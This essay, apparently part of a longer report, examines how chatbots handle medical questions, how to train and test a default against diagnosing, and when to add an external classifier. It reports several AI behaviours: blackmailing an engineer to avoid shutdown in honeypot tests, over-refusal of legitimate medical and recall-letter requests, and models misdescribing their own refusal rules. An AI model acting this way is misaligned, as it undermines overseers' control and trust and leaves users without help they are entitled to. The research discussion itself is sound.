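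The most detailed measurements of chatbots' caution come from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions like those people type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked each of 17 language models every question three times.

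They then counted the replies with a disclaimer, meaning an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. The table groups the models by year of release:

| Year of release | Models | Average share of replies with a disclaimer | Highest share for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
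| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

Disclaimer use has clearly fallen, but the decline looks smooth largely because of a few models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, in the version OpenAI offered in early 2025. If the 2024 figure is a plain average, Gemini 1.5 Flash alone contributes 6.4 of its 7.5 percentage points, so most of that year's models had already nearly stopped using disclaimers. The line Sharma and colleagues fitted falls by 8.1 points a year, but it is based on only four yearly averages.

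They found a similar decline in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 27% of its replies about mammograms, 69% about chest X-rays and 26% about skin images. Even with the other three models near zero, a plain average across the four models would be about 10%.

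Disclaimer rates also varied by topic and risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. The image models included disclaimers more often for high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer, than for low-risk ones.

#### Disclaimers and refusals

The study measures disclaimers, not refusals. Under its definition, "Sorry, I can't help with that" has no disclaimer, while "I'm not a doctor, but you should rest your knee" has one even though it gives advice. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count recommendations to consult a doctor, so a model could refer every user to one and score zero. Still, the results suggest that one familiar kind of refusal, "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice", had become rare by 2025.

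*SpecEval* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models follow the intended policy, because it audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with the company's rules 79% of the time on average, but less often with the rule on regulated advice. A model can break that rule by diagnosing or by merely declining, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model gave too much advice.

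The newest models in the disclaimer study date from early 2025, several generations before those of late 2026. OpenAI has since released an evaluation suite for the whole Model Spec, which it says should make its models' behaviour easier for outsiders to study. Counting how often successive models refuse the same medical questions would be more useful here than an overall compliance score.

#### Why fewer refusals would not prove an override

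Developers have been trying to reduce refusals, so if assistants now refuse fewer medical questions than they did in 2022, that would not by itself show that text in favour of medical chatbots has weakened their training. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in its specification to "safe completion", which is meant to produce more helpful replies near safety boundaries. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing.

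Neither change was specifically about health, but both could affect medical replies. A model trained to drop needless caveats might also drop medical disclaimers, even if nobody intended this. Sharma and colleagues say that the companies' secrecy about their models makes it difficult to link the decline to any particular update.

An override requires that a model behave differently from how its developer trained it to behave. Such a difference can also have ordinary causes. CNA reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 specification. A model that diagnosed a torn ligament might therefore have had too little training on the rule, or have been trained on an older one. To attribute the diagnosis to statements in the training data, an experimenter would have to compare models that had the same post-training but were trained on different documents before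 it.

### Should an assistant decline?

The most obvious reason for an assistant to decline is that it could be wrong. Sharma and colleagues argue that models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and that users who mistake their replies for expert guidance may delay treatment or treat themselves inappropriately. An assistant also can't do a physical examination. A doctor could press on a swollen knee, compare it with the other one and take the patient's temperature to distinguish a minor strain from an infection that needs urgent treatment. The user may not know which details to mention, and can't tell from a fluent reply that something was missing.

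More accurate models weaken this argument but don't remove it. Sharma and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on medical images included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They consider this a safety concern, because a model that is usually right gives users less reason to check the answers that are wrong. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case, but don't ask models to stop answering.

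Developers also have a legal reason for caution. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government says that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their doctor. Shifting responsibility to users protects the company but doesn't help a user who has already followed bad advice. A refusal meant to avoid a lawsuit may also differ from one meant to protect the patient, because a company is less likely to face a claim from someone its assistant refused to advise.

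The case for helping depends on what the user would do otherwise. A refusal does little harm to someone who can see a doctor that afternoon, but it may leave someone who has no doctor, or can't afford one, with a guess or a search engine. The danger is greatest when the user doesn't know that the symptoms are urgent, because a flat refusal doesn't tell them to get help immediately. OpenAI's examples reflect this concern. When a user says they might kill themselves, the company counts "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as a violation and expects the assistant to respond with support and crisis contacts.

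In remarks quoted by Feedbagel, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, defended ChatGPT as a resource for understanding health information but not a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI benefits from that position, and his remarks are not evidence that users end up healthier. Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers and did not follow any patients. A fair test would randomly assign people with real symptoms to an assistant that declines or one that gives limited help, then record who sought care in time. Without such results, the strongest conclusion is that a confident diagnosis and a bare refusal both have foreseeable drawbacks, and that a reply with information and guidance on when to see a doctor avoids the worst drawbacks of each.

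### Why conditional help is harder to teach by example

A blanket refusal depends only on whether the question is medical. In 2023, 12 examples of such refusals were enough for Llama-2 7B Chat to extend the pattern to most body parts the examples did not cover. Conditional help depends on several facts, such as how serious the symptoms are, whether the topic is mental health, whether the operator has changed the default, and whether the user wants information or a diagnosis. If each of these four had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and a developer who demonstrated half of them would leave the model to infer the other eight.

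The right reply can also change with a single detail. Rest and ice may be reasonable suggestions for a knee that swelled after a long run, but not for a hot, swollen knee in a user with a fever. From the first case, a model could learn that it is safe to give advice about knees, or that it is safe to give advice about mild injuries. As in the dispatcher experiment, text from earlier in training could determine which rule it adopts.

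Weak influences also have more effect in such borderline cases. If a model is equally likely to inform or diagnose, the 0.58-nat shift that barely affected a firm refusal in 2023 would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 50% to 64%. This is an inference, since Meinke and Evans measured refusals, not diagnoses.

Comparing "Sure" with "Sorry" as first words would miss this change. In OpenAI's examples, the approved reply about dizziness begins with "Dizziness", and an approved reply to a user asking about suicide begins with "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way". Scoring replies by their first words would misclassify the second as a refusal, although it goes on to offer a crisis line. To find out whether statements have altered conditional help, a researcher would have to read whole replies and judge separately whether each one informs, diagnoses, refers the user to a doctor or offers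 no help.

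## Training a safe default that holds

A developer can strengthen a default by teaching the reasons for it, rewarding the general traits behind it, training on the exact requests it concerns, or improving the data. The main studies of these methods did not test a default about medical advice against opposing statements in training data, so we can only infer how their results apply to that conflict.

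### Teaching reasons as well as replies

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, which are simulated situations that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%, or by about 0.5 nats.

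They then generated new transcripts with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but in the new one it explained why more often. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

A set of only 3 million tokens worked equally well, although it looked much less like the tests. It consisted of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

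In a separate experiment, generated documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

In June 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind reported a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash, which helps separate the effects of documents and chats. They generated blog posts, emails and other documents describing a Gemini with good traits, and chats in which the assistant showed those traits. The chats improved behaviour on all the safety tests, to varying degrees. The documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the chats, and were much better at teaching the model to name the traits. But the first models trained on documents could name the traits without reliably showing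 them in conversation.

This suggests training a medical default with documents that explain the policy and chats in which the assistant follows it. In a chat about a swollen knee, the assistant could explain that it won't name a single cause because it can't feel whether the joint is hot.

Training on documents is hard to get right. The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks without positive results and often damaged the model's general abilities. The model may also associate what it learns with the wrong character. Even after training on the constitution, Claude models answered differently depending on whether Kutasov and colleagues asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a honeypot that gave the AI another name, which is a concern for any hospital that renames its assistant.

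### Rewarding broad traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained general traits instead of a particular policy. The 15 traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote difficult conversations to test each trait, along with criteria for judging the replies. The conversations cover 12 fields, including health, law and engineering.

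These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. It scored significantly lower on three. Across all 53, its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

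The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of the ten evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations didn't significantly improve any.

One reply from the trait-trained model comes close to the default in OpenAI's specification. When a user whose eyes itch every spring demands a definite diagnosis, the comparison model replies, "That's classic hay fever", while the trait-trained model replies that the pattern most strongly fits seasonal allergies but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online.

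#### Health without health examples

Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that health replies improved even when they left health and science out of the trait conversations, so the traits carried over to health without trait examples from that field. The standard 95% of the model's data probably still included health conversations, and the researchers write in their summary of the paper that OpenAI uses health data across its training stages. The paper's introduction mentions ten health and mental health evaluations for this model, but the chart of its results shows only four.

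#### More refusals, and limited protection

The model trained on all 12 fields also refused more often:

| Evaluation | Refusals, comparison model | Refusals, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chats | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| HealthBench, internal version | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 7.0% | 40.0% |

Refusals of medical questions increased by about 2.6 nats. A developer who wants flat refusals might welcome this, but many of these refusals could violate OpenAI's rule. Refusals do not explain all the gains, since the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

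The traits gave little protection against training on bad medical advice. After such training, the trait-trained model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a comparison model. The traits gave much more protection on a general misalignment test, where the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. But this comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

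### Training on the requests themselves

The most direct approach is to train on the kind of request that causes the problem. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a persuasive letter warning that a brand-name drug had new side effects and recommending the generic instead. The two are the same drug, so the letter would mislead patients. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote it for all 50 drugs, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the brand and generic names.

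The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 examples of rejecting such requests. To produce the examples, they gave other models permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts, then left both hints out of the training prompts. They tested the fine-tuned models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data:

| Model | Rejected before | Rejected after | Rejected with the correct reason after |
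|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues report similar improvements for requests about singers, writers and places with two names. A few hundred examples about medicines therefore taught the models a rule that applied well outside medicine. But all the test requests had the same flaw, so the result doesn't show that the models became better at rejecting other kinds of bad medical request.

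The fine-tuned models also rejected some valid requests. Of 20 such requests, including some for letters about real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. The researchers do not regard this as over-rejection, because the models explained their doubts, but a user with a genuine recall notice would still not have received the letter. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

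Training a model on situations similar to a test can also make the test misleading. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on situations resembling their honeypots, the models misbehaved less in the honeypots but did not improve on a broader set of automated checks. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems. The default of declining to give medical advice is fairly narrow, so a developer could reasonably train on medical questions and leave some conditions out of training to use for testing.

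### Checking and adding to the data

Since a 2% share of contrary examples outweighed the documents in the dispatcher experiment, a developer should search every demonstration, including those in general collections of helpful chats, for replies that break the policy. If 2% of the medical replies break it, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, so a developer would probably need an automated classifier to check the whole set.

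Examples that are individually correct can still teach a bad habit. Google DeepMind wrote examples to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If every medical example ends with advice to see a doctor, an assistant could add that advice even when asked how many bones are in the wrist.

To find such habits, the team had a language model read batches of transcripts and list recurring patterns. It merged patterns that appeared in more than one batch, then counted how often each occurred in a larger sample. When the researchers removed examples that opened by validating the user's emotions, the trained model's use of such openings fell from 26% to 20%. The method is designed to find common patterns and could easily miss a contradiction in 2% of the data, so it does not replace a search for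 policy violations.

Developers can also add training text that supports the default. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering out discussion of AI. For medicine, the added text might include stories in which an assistant explains why it does not give a diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

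The added text needs checking too. In many of Google DeepMind's early documents, a character criticised Gemini and later realised it had been right. The researchers suspect this gave the model a mixed signal. A story in which a patient objects to an assistant's caution and later accepts it would likewise include a statement against the default.

### A test for a medical default

Suppose a model's default is to explain what could cause a symptom and when to see a doctor, without giving a diagnosis. A developer wants to know whether the model also does this for conditions missing from the demonstrations, and whether statements in the training data that favour diagnosis have weakened the default.

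#### Matched models

The developer trains one copy of the model on the statements and another on the same amount of medical text that does not mention AI. The developer then trains both copies on identical demonstrations.

One pair of copies is not enough, because training runs differ by chance. With as much variation as in the 2023 medical experiment, five pairs would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.96 nats, too wide to distinguish the average effect of 0.58 nats from zero. Twenty pairs would narrow it to about ±0.36 nats. A developer could train the 20 pairs using a small model and check the result with a few runs on a large one.

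#### Conditions and wordings

In this example, the demonstrations cover 30 conditions and leave out ten. The statements favour diagnosing five of the ten and do not mention the other five. If the model trained on the statements diagnoses more often only for the first five, the effect is specific to the conditions in the statements. If it diagnoses more often for all ten, the statements have made it generally more willing to diagnose. The developer should choose the conditions at random in each run, so that an unusually easy one does not distort the result.

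Each condition needs many wordings, because a refusal of one wording may not extend to another. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) compared plain harmful requests with reworded versions. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the plain requests and 23% of the reworded ones, and for o4-mini the rates were 94% and 75%. When asking about a knee problem, one user might name the joint, another might only describe pain on the stairs, and a third might insist on a one-word answer.

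Some tests should be whole conversations, which can reveal faults that a single question can't, such as the model giving in when a user objects. Google DeepMind used an automated tester that spent five turns trying to make the model break a policy, changing its approach after each reply. Other tests should give the assistant a different name or put it in a hospital's product. The developer also needs to include questions the model should answer fully, to catch the over-rejection that Chen and colleagues observed.

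#### Sampled replies

The developer should sample replies with the same settings the finished product will use. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes a model always output the most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but it could hide a diagnosis that appears in 2% of ordinary replies.

Small samples can also miss rare failures. If 100 independent replies contain no diagnosis, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.8%, the developer would need roughly 3,500 independent replies from each model. Repeated replies to one question are not fully independent, so testing a new wording is more informative than sampling an old one again.

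Too few samples can also make a model's behaviour look more certain than it is. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) normally tested each request in only three wordings, with one reply to each, so the possible refusal rates were 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Gondil found almost no requests that models refused 40% to 60% of the time and concluded that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous, but three replies cannot produce a rate in that range.

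Graders need a clear rule for what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human graders to count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the main information. A reply about knees that contains only general encouragement would therefore count. In other languages, an apparent refusal may only be a failure to understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models. Of these, 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were unusable or avoided the task because of the language. Graders should count these unusable or evasive replies separately.

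#### Token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal a shift too small to show up in the sampled replies. Because "Sure" and "Sorry" do not distinguish information from diagnosis, the developer can compare two prewritten replies to a question *x*. Reply *a* gives a diagnosis, and reply *b* follows the policy. If *S* is the model trained on the statements and *N* is the matched model, the shift in log-odds towards diagnosis is

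$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_S(a\mid x)}{p_S(b\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p_N(a\mid x)}{p_N(b\mid x)}.$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. The developer should average over several pairs of replies, since a model might never write the exact sentences in any one pair.

#### Repeating the test

The developer should run the test after the documents, after supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning and after any later fine-tuning by a customer. Hu and colleagues found that a tendency could disappear after one stage and return during the next, so one good result does not settle the matter. The combined results suggest different remedies:

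| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both models diagnose conditions missing from the demonstrations | The demonstrations fit a narrower rule | Demonstrate more conditions and explain the rule |
| Only the model with the statements does so | The statements chose between rules or weakened the default | Add demonstrations that contradict the statements |
| Token probabilities shift but replies do not change | The effect is too small to show in the sample | Keep the model under test through later training |
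| Both models pass, then fail after more training | The later data weakened the default | Check those data and repeat the demonstrations |

When the developer adds demonstrations about a condition, that condition is no longer held out, so the next round needs new ones.

### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking the assistant whether it diagnoses users would take much less work, but its answer may not match its behaviour. Mittal asked four models for their rules in 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests in separate conversations. Behaviour matched the stated rules 80% of the time for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama 3.3 70B. In most violations, the model complied with a type of request it had said it always refused. The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no testable rule for 13 of the 45 categories.

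These percentages are somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the stated rules and judged the ambiguous replies. Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as external to the four models in the study, but it was one of them.

Models predict their own refusals better when asked about a specific request. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent it in a new conversation. The predictions were right 80% to 96% of the time overall, but only 56% to 79% for requests that a model only sometimes refused. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so high confidence did not reliably mean a prediction was right.

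Self-reports are therefore least reliable for borderline requests, where a small shift changes the most replies. Medical questions may well be borderline. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for "specialized advice". Documents that change only what a model says about its policy could make self-reports even less reliable. A self-report can at least show that the model has learned the policy's wording.

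### When to add a safeguard outside the model

Training can make failures rarer, but no finite set of test questions can show that they never happen. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are not sufficient by themselves and recommend monitoring during training. For a deployed assistant, a developer can add a separate classifier that checks each reply before the user sees it.

Training a safe default that holds is worth doing when even a rare failure could cause serious harm, as with advice on drug doses or on suddenly stopping a medicine. It also makes sense when customers can fine-tune the model, because the developer can't test every version they create. A hospital that wants a qualified person to approve every diagnosis should enforce this in its software, whatever the model's default is.

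Suppose a model gives an unwanted diagnosis in 1% of a million replies, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These rates are invented.) Blocking every flagged reply reduces the diagnoses that reach users from 10,000 to 1,000, but it also blocks about 9,900 acceptable replies, more than the 9,000 diagnoses it stops. If blocking an acceptable reply could delay urgent care, the developer may prefer to send flagged replies to a human reviewer or replace them with safe general information.

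The classifier should also fail in different cases from the assistant. If the developer builds both from the same base model, they may have learned from the same articles in favour of medical chatbots, and the classifier could approve the diagnoses it is meant to stop. The developer therefore needs to test the assistant with and without the classifier. Otherwise, a good combined result could hide a weakening default, which is the only protection for a customer who uses the model without the classifier.
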